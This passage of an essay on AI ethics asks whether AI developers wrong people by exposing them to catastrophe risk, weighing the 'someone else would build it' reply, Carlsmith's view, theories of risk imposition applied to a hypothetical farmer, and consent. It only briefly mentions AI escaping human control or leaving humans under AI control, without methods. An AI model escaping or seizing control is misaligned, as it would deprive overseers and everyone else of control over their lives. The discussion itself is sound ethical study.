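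In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like repeatedly rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. This is a fair objection to a constant p, but it offers developers little protection from the charge, because they can answer for a risk that depends on their choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

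Most of the danger probably lies with later, more capable models, since developers worry most about superintelligence. This year's model may carry little risk of its own and still bring a dangerous one closer, and the second effect matters more for premise 2 of the charge. The premise as first stated is too strong, because much of a 10% or 25% risk depends on things developers have yet to do. This year they are imposing only the part of the risk that their present work adds, and the charge requires that part to be substantial.

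### The reply that someone else would build it anyway

How much a developer adds to the risk depends on what would happen without it. A developer may say that if it stopped, a less careful rival would take its place, so its work leaves people no worse off and perhaps safer.

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company leads the field at the critical time, and 30% if a rival does. The careful company does not necessarily halve the risk by competing, because it might not end up in the lead and its presence might make everyone hurry.

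| What happens | Chance that the careful company leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| It joins, and nobody speeds up | 40% | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| It joins, and the added pressure raises both risks by 8 points | 40% | 23% | 38% | 32% |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | – | – | – | About 0% |

In the second row, the careful company cuts the overall risk by six percentage points. In the third, it raises the risk by two, even though it is still the safest developer. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends once somebody wins. If the careful company built its system at a 15% risk and the rival then built one anyway at an independent 30% risk, the total would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or about 40%.

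A company that believes it is in the second row can tell the public that its work has improved their prospects. But the least careful developer can't truthfully say this, and every developer has a motive to think it is one of the careful ones. Häggström notes that OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI later arose from distrust of OpenAI. The belief that it is better to build AI oneself than to leave it to rivals has helped produce much of the competition that each company now cites as its reason for continuing.

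People also disagree about the right comparison. A careful company's work might be an improvement over a world in which only that company stays out, even if the companies' work together creates nearly all the risk compared with a world in which they all stop.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that he made no difference, because the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

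In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Y goes ahead because he knows the man is about to die. Parfit thought that Y acts as he should and that only X harms the man.

Parfit told such cases apart by looking for the smallest group of people who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. That group is X and Y together in the shooting but X alone in the poisoning, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

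For AI developers, this suggests asking whether a company would stop if its rivals did. A company that would, and that really does lower the risk in the meantime, is somewhat like Y in the poisoning. A company that would continue is like one of the shooters, and cannot excuse itself by citing what its rivals are doing. Amodei's support for legally required pauses is some evidence that Anthropic is like Y. The Center for AI Safety alleges that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, which, if true, is evidence against this.

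The comparison with Y is generous to the developers, because the poisoned man was certain to die, whereas nobody has yet made an AI catastrophe certain. If every developer would stop once all the others had, the danger would persist only because they had failed to agree, and they would share responsibility for it. The reply works only if at least one developer would build superintelligence whatever the others did.

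A company might say instead that its contribution is too small to matter, perhaps because it brings superintelligence forward by only a few days. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers inflict agony. If Parfit is right that each of them acts wrongly, then a company can't defend adding to a large shared risk just by showing that its contribution is small.

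The claim that someone else would build frontier AI anyway weakens the reply that developers can still stop. If rivals would carry on, people already face a danger that no single company can remove by stopping, so most of the reassurance in that reply is lost. The claim about rivals helps a company only by spreading responsibility for the danger among developers.

### Carlsmith's argument and its critics

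Carlsmith accepts most of the case against AI development but stops short of saying that Anthropic should close. He argues that the direct benefits of advanced AI, such as medical and economic ones, do not currently justify the existential risk of developing superintelligence, whoever develops it. He thinks this is probably true even for someone entirely selfish, who would do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe.

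The only kind of justification he finds viable is that somebody else might build superintelligence instead. He adds that this argument is easy to make badly, for example by saying that others will build it anyway and one would like to be involved. He calls the solution in principle capability restraint, in which developers and governments would agree that nobody should build superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely, and would enforce that agreement.

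Carlsmith writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of the companies now trying to build superintelligence to do so. He objects to any private company imposing such a risk, and thinks that ideally no single government should be able to either. He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. The best he has found amounts to getting lucky, or having AI systems that people only half trust solve the problem very quickly.

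Yet Carlsmith does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. He considers the objection that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. On this view, perhaps Anthropic should act as it wants everyone to act. Carlsmith answers that some developers appear ready to continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not bring about theirs.

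He also believes, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm. It is better placed than outsiders to study frontier models, share evidence of danger and press for regulation, and he feels worse about the present situation when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this thought experiment should include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing good things that would badly hurt its business.

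One reader commented under Carlsmith's post that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", yet reaches the opposite conclusion. The same reader thought he had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the companies, for instance by seeking an international treaty. This is a better objection to Carlsmith's choice of job than to his view about closing Anthropic, since he supports such agreements himself. But it does expose a gap in the argument. If a company worth more than a trillion dollars shut itself down for fear of causing extinction, the shock might do more for a treaty than the company's lobbying does, though nobody knows because no frontier developer has tried it.

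Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps to explain why companies continue, but he does not think it excuses them. He thinks that acting on this reasoning while pursuing short-term gain is antisocial, like always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He also doubts the common claim that China would keep racing even if others stopped, since its leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do.

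Häggström and Carlsmith disagree largely about a question of fact, which is whether another developer would go ahead regardless and is close enough behind for it to matter. Saunders warns companies against assuming that a race is close without checking. A competitor that has kept up by copying the leader might slow down if the leader stopped. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, the reply has some force for a single American company, because another would soon take its place, but less for all the American companies together, particularly if Chinese developers rely on copying them.

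The reply also does not justify much of what companies do. At most, it justifies staying in the race in a way that lowers the overall risk, and a company would have to show that each new model and its overall pace of development meet that condition.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short declaration against the company. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers had in mind the February policy change, Anthropic's lobbying and its pitch to investors. More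 than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signatories include several moral philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan, Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably don't think building it wrongs anybody. The list is therefore better evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic than of agreement that AI development endangers everyone. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. That complaint wouldn't apply to a developer that never claimed to be careful, even if it exposed people to just as much risk.

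## What theories of risk imply for AI development

If AI developers are raising everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe, whether they wrong anyone when the catastrophe never happens depends on what is bad about exposing people to risk. Some philosophers think the exposure is itself a harm. Others think it can wrong people without harming them, and still others think nobody has a complaint until the harm occurs.

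An imaginary case can test all of these views. A farmer who is sixty years old in 2026 lives far from the nearest town and never hears of AI. No catastrophe happens, and she dies of old age thirty years later, but developers' work exposed her to a chance of being killed. That chance is 10% in one version of the case, close to several of the stated probabilities, and 0.01% in the other, which is Yann LeCun's upper limit. Both figures are the risk that developers' present work adds.

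The farmer bears a pure risk. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, uses the term for a risk that never leads to the harm it threatens and that the person exposed to it doesn't know about. The farmer lost no sleep and took no precautions, so she can complain only of the exposure itself. That makes her the hardest case for the claim that AI developers already wrong people. If they wrong her, they presumably wrong almost everyone alive.

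### A worse prospect as a harm

The farmer has the most direct complaint if the risk itself counts as a harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) argues that people "have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks", and that anyone who imposes such a risk sets back that interest and leaves them worse off. Her example is an aeroplane with a neglected engine. The passengers would rather be on a sound aeroplane, so the negligence harms them during the flight even if they land safely. On this view, developers would have harmed the farmer in 2026 even though she lives a long life. A 0.01% risk would also harm her, though far less than a 10% risk.

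Finkelstein defines risk as the real chance of harm, whatever anyone believes about it, and measures it by how often harm follows in similar cases. Aeroplanes with defective engines crash at a measurable rate, but nobody knows how often a species survives building superintelligence, and the probabilities that developers have stated are only opinions. If AI could never have escaped human control, just as the atmosphere could never have caught fire during the 1945 atomic bomb test, then on Finkelstein's theory developers did not harm the farmer by exposing her to that apparent danger. Whether they did harm her depends on the real chance of losing control of AI, which nobody knows yet.

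The theory also requires developers to have thwarted one of the farmer's desires. She has no opinion about AI, but she would surely object to an unwanted chance of being killed by anything. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks this is the wrong kind of desire. Suppose Dan wants it to snow only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, people want to be free of risk because they want to be free of harm. The farmer wanted to stay alive and she did, so developers thwarted nothing that she wanted for its own sake.

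The legal philosopher Stephen Perry makes a related objection. According to Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, he holds that a person's interest in not facing a risk of injury merely derives from their interest in not being injured, and that only a setback to the underlying interest is a harm. Placani replies that Perry assumes the point in dispute, that risk never sets back an underlying interest.

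Rowe asks when a risk is supposed to harm the person exposed to it. He imagines that Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that points at Adam, who notices nothing. The gun will fire if ball 13 comes out, but a perfect predictor knows it won't. Someone looking after Adam's interests who heard this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do not affect Adam's interests. Finkelstein's defenders might reply that real people have no such predictor. But then the risk exists only in somebody's imperfect knowledge, and Rowe doubts that one person's belief can set back another person's interests.

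Bowen also raises a puzzle about how these harms add up. Suppose one person faces a 50% risk of electrocution and another a 25% risk, and both then receive the same shock. Most people would say they suffered equal harm, but if risk is itself a harm, the person who faced the higher risk suffered more. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, but Bowen finds no principled reason why it should. The puzzle makes the theory less credible in general, though it does not arise for the farmer, who never receives the shock.

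Zhou writes in *Undesirably risky affairs* that the dominant view is that exposure to risk is not a harm, and defends the desire-based account against that view. Bowen's objection seems the most damaging in the farmer's case, because her life went as she wanted, but it leaves open whether developers wronged her. Rowe himself notes that, on several plausible accounts, a drunk driver who narrowly misses an unsuspecting pedestrian wrongs the pedestrian.

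### Being made a target

Placani accepts that some risks are harms but explains the harm differently. She thinks people have an interest in dignity, which others set back when they deny a person's equal moral worth. In one of her examples, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, until a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is worse off because her daughter has made her a target, even though the daughter never fired.

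Unlike the daughter, the developers who have stated a probability of catastrophe do not appear to want one, and several are trying to prevent it. Placani's argument covers only people who impose a risk in order to harm someone. She says that reckless and negligent risks can also damage a person's dignity, but does not try to settle which of them do. Her argument as it stands therefore doesn't establish whether the farmer is wronged. Extending it would require showing that continuing development despite the risk treats the farmer's life as unimportant, which is much easier to argue if the risk is 10% than if it is 0.01%.

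Placani explains the duty not to expose people to risk by the disrespect that doing so shows them. Bowen thinks this is backwards and that the exposure is disrespectful because there is a duty against it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty. Rowe objects that an act can show this disrespect without creating any risk. He imagines Beth firing at Adam with a six-shooter that she reasonably believes holds one live bullet. The bullet is a blank, so Adam was never in danger, but Beth has still treated his life as hers to gamble with.

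This counts against the claim that risk harms people, but it may support the charge against developers. If Beth wrongs Adam even when the round is a blank, then developers who believe they are imposing a 10% risk might be wronging the farmer even if AI was safe all along.

### Lost security and dread

Many people want to keep their health, home and income, and also want them to be secure. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, tests whether security is good in itself by comparing three hypothetical women who have a heart scan on their thirtieth birthday. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. Someone with the defect has less than a 3% chance of surviving it for ten years, yet all three women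 live outwardly identical lives until they die in a car accident at forty.

Bao is in the farmer's position. Given the choice beforehand, many people would prefer Carol's life to Bao's. Herington concludes that, in retrospect, Bao's life was no worse than Carol's, because feeling secure and believing oneself secure are what contribute to well-being. Bao and the farmer had both. The farmer could plan around next year's harvest because she believed she could count on it, even if that belief was less well founded than she thought.

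The philosopher Seth Lazar sees more value in actual security. In passages that Bowen quotes, he argues that avoidably making people depend on luck to escape wrongful harm is itself a harm, because it gives them less control over their lives. The farmer did depend on luck, or at least on developers getting things right, for thirty years. But she had never controlled most of the things that might have killed her, and it is hard to say how one more unknown danger made her life worse.

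Herington uses examples of natural dangers because, when people impose a risk, judgements about their conduct get mixed up with judgements about the victim's well-being. In the farmer's case, the sense that something bad happened to her may well be a judgement about the developers' conduct.

Dread is a less controversial harm. If someone reads that an Anthropic safety researcher thinks AI could kill all humans, and then lies awake for a month, they are worse off. Their complaint depends on no fact about AI except that the prospect frightens people. The farmer, who never heard of the danger, has no such complaint, whether the risk was 10% or 0.01%.

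Even frightened people may not have a claim against developers. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) distinguishes distress that depends on a belief, such as fear or grief, from distress that does not, such as pain or nausea. She thinks people have a claim against others not to cause them pain or nausea, but she does not extend this to fear, partly because fear can be irrational and people bear some responsibility for its intensity and duration.

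Dread is also a poor measure of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% may suffer more than someone who puts it at 10%, although developers expose them both to the same risk. A developer could reduce the world's dread by keeping its risk estimates secret, without making anyone safer.

### A right against being put at risk

Even if the risk did not harm the farmer, developers may have breached a duty to her by imposing it. The simplest such duty would correspond to a right not to be exposed to any risk of harm. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines the standard objection that such a right would rule out all ordinary activities. Defenders of the right can reply either that it covers only risks above some threshold or that others may sometimes infringe it.

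Thomson considers whether people have a right only against high risks. Her main example is a man who clears his land by throwing a log onto the highway. A neighbour who walks to work that way sees the log in time. The man has perhaps put the neighbour at risk, but Thomson would rather not say that he infringed a claim held by everybody who could have got there, including somebody who was in Hong Kong that day and might have flown home and tripped over the log. But she doubts that anyone can say how high a risk must be to count as high. There is also no single harm whose probability one could measure, since the neighbour might have suffered anything from a bruise to a broken neck.

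These difficulties are smaller for AI. A catastrophe would affect the person in Hong Kong as surely as the neighbour, so nobody has to decide who is close enough to count. The harm is also fairly definite, at least if the catastrophe is extinction. If the risk is 10%, developers would be doing something like playing Russian roulette on the farmer with one bullet in ten chambers. If there is any right against high risk, that surely infringes it. If the risk is 0.01%, whether they infringe the right depends on where the threshold for high risk lies.

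Thomson herself does not rely on such a right. Suppose she plays Russian roulette on a man called Smith, who survives and never finds out. She thinks she has acted wrongly, because she imposed a high risk on him without justification, but she sees no need to explain this by appeal to a claim Smith had against her. If she is right, developers might be acting impermissibly at 10% without wronging the farmer, rather like the man who dumped his mattress in the woods. Acting wrongly without wronging the person put at risk seems odd in Smith's case, since she pointed the gun only at him, but it is more plausible for AI development, which singles nobody out.

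In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends a right against all risks, however small, but denies that the right is absolute. He borrows from Thomson the idea that people may infringe a right if enough good comes of it. Someone who suddenly needs a little of a neighbour's medicine to survive may take it if the neighbour is away on holiday and has plenty to spare. They may not take it merely for pleasure, or if the neighbour needs it to survive. The heavier the burden on the person who holds the right, the more good it takes to justify the infringement.

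McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. The farmer has thirty years left to live. If years of life are a fair measure of the harm and the catastrophe would come at once, a 10% risk of death is as bad as losing three years for certain, and a 0.01% risk is as bad as losing about a day.

The pleasure of a drive in the country is enough to justify the tiny risk it imposes on people who live near the road. At the other end of the scale, McCarthy thinks that in normal circumstances no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent. He gives no figure for that risk, but a 10% chance of death must be close to this end. On his theory, developers infringe the farmer's right whether their work gives her a 10% or a 0.01% chance of death. They wrong her only if the good their work does fails to sufficiently outweigh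 the burden on her, so the charge depends heavily on the expected benefits of AI.

McCarthy's theory also accounts for how many people bear the risk. He imagines a man with a noxious chemical and a safe but rather expensive way to dispose of it. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, while pouring it into the river would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. McCarthy thinks that if saving the money doesn't justify using the pond, it doesn't justify using the river either. A right against all risk can explain this judgement if many small infringements add up to a stronger objection. If people had a right only against high risk, and one in a million were too low to count, using the river would infringe nobody's right, so that right could not explain the judgement.

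For the sake of argument, McCarthy treats a 1-in-100,000 risk of death as high. The farmer's 0.01% risk is ten times that, and eight billion other people face the same risk. Counting only people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 at 0.01% and 800 million at 10%.

Critics object that McCarthy's theory devalues rights, because drivers infringe one every time they pass a stranger. McCarthy replies that a trivial infringement needs only a trivial justification, and he suspects that people take very small risks to very large numbers of people too lightly. His theory is weaker when it adds together the rights of different people. He concedes that nobody has a complete account of how rights combine, and the farmer could fairly ask why the number of other people at risk should affect what developers owe her.

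Intentions may also matter. McCarthy imagines a drive in the country that exposes a man called Jones to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a game of Russian roulette played on Jones with a million-chamber gun. The risk and the pleasure are the same, but many people would condemn only the game. He suggests that the amount of good needed to justify an act could depend on whether the person intends a bad outcome or merely foresees it. Developers are more like the driver in this respect, which may help their case if the risk is 0.01%. It helps much less at 10%, because a driver who foresaw a one-in-ten chance of killing Jones would be wrong to make the trip.

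### Losing every safe option at once

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. A trap on a path takes away the option of stepping there safely, even if nobody ever steps there. Oberdiek holds that people need an adequate range of acceptable options to direct their own lives, so a risk can diminish their autonomy without injuring them. He calls this loss a non-material harm. Someone who thinks the farmer's life went no worse could decline to call the loss a harm and still hold that developers wrong her by taking away her safe options.

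Oberdiek's theory is easier to apply now than Finkelstein's, because it does not require knowing the real chance of catastrophe. A Jotwell (a site where legal scholars discuss recent work) review of his book explains that he judges risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have. People also have a duty to take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before they act. A developer therefore could not defend itself by claiming ignorance that a reasonable investigation would have removed.

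Nobody can move away from the danger of AI, and that is the most important fact about it here. Someone who discovers a trap can take another path, and someone who lives below an unsafe dam can move house, though it may cost them a great deal. Developers have made every option the farmer has less safe, because the same catastrophe would reach her even if she sold her land, emigrated or lived in a cave.

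This seems to make Oberdiek's complaint as strong as it could be, but it also raises a difficulty. A trap on one path gives a walker a reason to choose another, but the farmer faces the same danger whatever she plants, so she can compare maize with beans exactly as she did before. If she had known about a 10% risk, she might have hesitated to plant fruit trees that take ten years to bear, but she didn't know, and she picked the fruit. It may be more accurate to say that developers made all her options slightly worse than that they reduced her choice.

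The theory also covers too few people. Placani points out that firing a gun at someone in a coma does not reduce their freedom of movement, though the act plainly matters morally. Bowen raises the same problem about babies and about a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. If risks wronged people only by taking away their options, the farmer would have a complaint against AI developers but her newborn grandson would not, although he faces the same danger and has more years to lose.

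At a 10% probability of harm, Oberdiek's theory still supports the farmer, provided that a danger affecting all her options can count as taking safe ones away. At 0.01%, most people would probably call those options acceptable. Some critics read Oberdiek as holding that any possibility of harm makes an option unsafe. On that reading, the probability would make no difference, but almost everything anyone does would take away other people's safe options.

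### Unchecked power

Carlsmith's objection to private companies being in a position to impose such a risk depends only partly on the size of the risk. It resembles an idea from republican political philosophy. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, and others in this tradition think that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used. For example, they consider a slave unfree even if the master is kind.

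Herington, citing Pettit and Placani, finds it plausible that imposing a risk on someone wrongs them even if it never harms them, because it disrespects their status as a moral and political equal. On this view, what matters about AI is who controls the decision to impose the risk. If a few companies can decide how much danger the world will face, and neither the people exposed to it nor anyone answerable to them can stop those companies, the companies wrong them by holding that power, even with good intentions. Effective public control would remove this wrong even if the risk stayed the same, though what would count as people's consent to the risk is a separate question.

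The probability matters much less on this theory than on others. If it were 0.01%, developers would still decide what risk to impose on the farmer's life, though they would have less power over whether she lives or dies.

However, the comparison with a master is imperfect. A master can choose whether to beat a slave, but developers control only whether to take the gamble, not whether it ends in catastrophe, and they lose along with everybody else if it does. The farmer has also lived most of her life within reach of governments that could start a nuclear war without asking her. Supporters of the republican view may reply that this was wrong too. If so, their complaint is largely about political arrangements, and governments that leave the companies unchecked deserve a good share of the blame.

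### Due regard

The philosopher Rahul Kumar defends a different account in *Risking and Wronging* (2015). As Rowe summarises it, one person wrongs another by failing to treat them as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. This contractualist account does not by itself settle how developers should weigh the farmer's prospects against the benefits of AI.

On this account, it matters how developers reached their decision. Suppose a company seriously asked whether it could justify the danger to someone who had never heard of AI and might gain little from it, and had reasons for going ahead that it could honestly offer her. That company has shown her some regard, even if its reasons turn out to be bad. A company that thought only about rivals and investors has shown her none. The public evidence does not settle which description fits each developer. Anthropic's risk reports suggest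 some concern for outsiders, but Musk's remark that he would like to be alive to see what happens gives such a person no justification for the danger.

This account can explain why Beth wrongs Adam when she fires the blank, since she does not treat him as someone to whom she must justify herself. On this account, developers could therefore wrong the farmer whether or not AI was ever dangerous. The size of the risk also matters less. A 0.01% risk is far easier to justify than a 10% risk, but a company that never considered whether it had to justify itself to the farmer would wrong him in either case.

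The drawback is that the farmer's complaint depends on what other people were thinking. Two companies might expose her to the same danger, and only the less thoughtful one would wrong her. A company might try to escape the charge by worrying publicly about the risk. Kumar's account can avoid this by requiring a good justification, but then whether she is wronged depends mostly on how good the justification is. Bowen's objection to Placani also applies, because nobody can say what regard the farmer was due without first deciding what risks others may impose on her.

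### If only actual harm counts

A sceptic can reject all these accounts and say that developers wrong only the people they actually harm. Tort law, under which people sue over injuries, has a similar requirement. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) collect statements from scholars that liability requires a loss or injury, and note that courts often describe harm as a general requirement. A pedestrian narrowly missed by a speeding car usually can't sue the driver for negligence. But this shows little about whether the driver wronged him. Courts may turn away people with no losses for practical reasons, such as the large number of people who could sue over a single act of dangerous driving.

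An example from Thomson makes a moral version of the view more attractive. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman, 2006) reports that she imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. If what someone ought not to have done can depend on how things turned out, then perhaps a fortunate outcome removes the farmer's complaint. On this view, she would have no complaint about AI if no catastrophe came, whether the risk had been 10% or 0.01%.

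This implies, strangely, that a company could raise the chance of extinction to 90% without ever wronging anyone who could object, because nobody would be left to complain afterwards. The implication is less strange for a catastrophe that leaves humans alive under AI control, because the survivors would have a grievance.

The view also gives little guidance to developers, who must decide before anyone knows the outcome. Oberdiek criticises Thomson's reliance on the actual facts, and the Jotwell reviewer finds his criticism persuasive. McCarthy, too, assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, though he grants that much can be said for the alternative.

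Even someone who counts only actual harm as a wrong can blame developers now. A person is reckless if they knowingly create a serious risk without good enough reason, even before anyone knows how things will turn out. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still been reckless. Placani notes that the criminal law punishes attempts and other incomplete crimes because of the offender's state of mind. Similarly, a government could stop developers who have publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, without having to identify anyone they had harmed.

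Thomson also describes a kind of regret that such people may have reason to feel. Somebody who nearly injured a neighbour can reasonably shudder about it years later, whereas it is neurotic to shudder because there might conceivably have been a baby under the doormat. If the risk really was 10%, developers looking back on the farmer's long life would have good reason to shudder, though they would owe her no apology on the view that only actual harm counts.

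### The verdicts on the farmer

The farmer's complaint is strongest under theories about how others may treat her and weakest under theories about how well her life went. Even the theories that support her complaint do so only if nothing, including the expected benefits of AI, justifies exposing her to the risk.

| Theory | Do developers wrong her at 10%? | Does the verdict change at 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|
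| A worse prospect is a harm (Finkelstein) | Yes, if the real chance was 10% | No, but the harm is far smaller |
| Setback to dignity (Placani) | Unsettled, because developers do not aim to harm her | Still unsettled, but a yes is harder to defend |
| Lost security | Yes for Lazar; Herington finds no loss of well-being | No, but any loss is far smaller |
| Dread | No, because she never knew | No |
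| Right against high risk | Yes | Depends on the threshold |
| Wrong to impose high risk, but no right against it (Thomson) | No, though they act impermissibly | No, but the act may now be permissible |
| Right against all risk (McCarthy) | Yes, unless an enormous good justifies it, if any could | Possibly; they still infringe her right, but far less good would justify it |
| Loss of safe options (Oberdiek) | Yes, if a danger common to all her options counts | Probably, unless the mere possibility of harm is enough |
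| Unchecked power (Pettit) | Yes, if nobody can effectively stop them | No |
| Due regard (Kumar) | Yes, if they did not treat her as owed a justification | No, but the risk is easier to justify |
| Only actual harm counts | No, though they may be reckless | No, but recklessness is harder to show |

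## Whether anyone has consented

If the passenger in Häggström's taxi and both relatives had told the driver to jump the gap, they could hardly have complained about the risk afterwards, even though the chance of a crash would have been the same. Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that philosophers sometimes call this the "moral magic" of consent. Premise 3 of the charge against AI developers is that the people they endanger have not accepted the risk. If those people had, most of the complaints that theories of risk support would no longer apply.

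### What valid consent requires

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. The person must be capable of deciding, understand the main risks and agree voluntarily. Their consent covers only a particular act as described to them. A patient who holds out an arm for a blood test has not agreed to donate a kidney. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best, and volunteers in medical research may withdraw at any point.

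Gaps in the science do not by themselves make consent invalid. People can validly consent to a drug trial before anyone knows all the side effects. Developers could therefore ask people to accept the risk of catastrophe without a reliable estimate of its probability. They would have to tell people that no such estimate exists, and that several people in the industry put the risk at 10% or more.

The lack of freedom to refuse is a bigger problem. A patient can avoid an operation by declining it, but nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe that way. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong raises the same difficulty about deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. It is unclear how anyone could voluntarily consent to such a project without being able to opt out.

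Not every risk requires consent. Governments change traffic rules in ways that affect accident rates on a large scale, and few people think they must ask each citizen first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that medicine needs stronger consent the riskier, more consequential and more controversial the intervention is, and the more "conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner". By that standard, building superintelligence would need stronger consent than almost anything done in a hospital, since developers stand to make a lot of money and supervise much of their own work.

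### Users and shareholders

A developer might argue that people accept the risks of AI by using it. Wong calls this implied consent, which an observer infers from what people do in a similar situation, often a market. The inference works for the patient's outstretched arm because everybody understands the gesture, but no such convention makes using a chatbot an agreement to risk extinction. The argument also doesn't cover people who don't use AI, and they face the same danger as everyone else. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of American adults, 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all.

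It is harder to say that someone hasn't consented if she has read Evan Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans and still pays Anthropic every month. She knows about the danger and helps to fund it, so her complaint seems weaker than that of the farmer who never hears of AI. But she may reason, correctly, that cancelling would leave her just as exposed and without a useful tool. Paying for the subscription doesn't mean she has agreed to the danger, just as someone who buys electricity from the only power station in the valley hasn't agreed to the risk that it explodes.

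Anthropic's shareholders come closer to informed consent, because the prospectus included a warning about existential risk and they were free not to buy. But not buying would have protected only their money, and the warning gave no probability. Many people will also own the shares through pension and index funds without seeing the prospectus. An investor who bought because she wants superintelligence built, and who understands what it might do, may well have accepted the danger to herself, but she can't accept it on behalf of other people.

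### Governments and voters

Perhaps governments can accept the risk on behalf of their citizens. Suppose a legislature examined the stated probabilities, debated whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence, and licensed them to do it. Citizens on the losing side would not have consented individually, but their representatives would have made the decision openly and could reverse it.

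In the United States, the companies are going ahead mainly because nobody has forbidden them to. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes federal proposals that still differed in June on whether government review of the most capable models before release should be voluntary or compulsory. State laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information rather than ask permission.

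A government's inaction is hard to interpret as approval, because it may also result from deadlock, bad information or pressure from lobbyists. Legislators who consider a limit on AI and vote it down have at least made a decision, but they have decided only that the law will not stop the companies. People can still have grounds for complaint about something legal, as they do when a friend breaks a promise that the law does not enforce.

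The larger problem is that Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. Even if every one of them voted for an explicit licence, the other 96% would face the danger without having had a vote. Governments already endanger foreigners with nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases, for example, but those foreigners often object, and past impositions are a poor precedent for a new one.

Sam Altman once seemed to take this point seriously. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls a 2016 interview in which he said that OpenAI was planning a way to let people across much of the world elect members of a new governing board. He explained that if he were not involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up such a board. The article calls Altman's statement a lie, though he may have meant it and later dropped the plan.

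### If everyone had a veto

If developers must have each person's consent, each person has a veto. Häggström, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, says this would in practice prohibit any project that affects many people and stop much of the technological progress that has made the world richer. Anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent.

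The numbers show how demanding a universal veto would be. Suppose each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of everybody else. The chance that all of them would agree is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.03%

or about one in 3,000. Real people refuse far more often than that, and babies cannot consent to anything.

This is a good reason not to require everyone's consent for every project that puts someone at risk. But it helps AI developers less than it may seem to, because the absurd results come from ordinary projects, such as airports and chemical plants, which expose each person to a small risk. A veto that applied only to projects with a substantial chance of killing everyone would leave nearly all of industry unaffected. It would still have a serious drawback, because one stubborn person could block something that everybody else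 wanted and that might save their lives.

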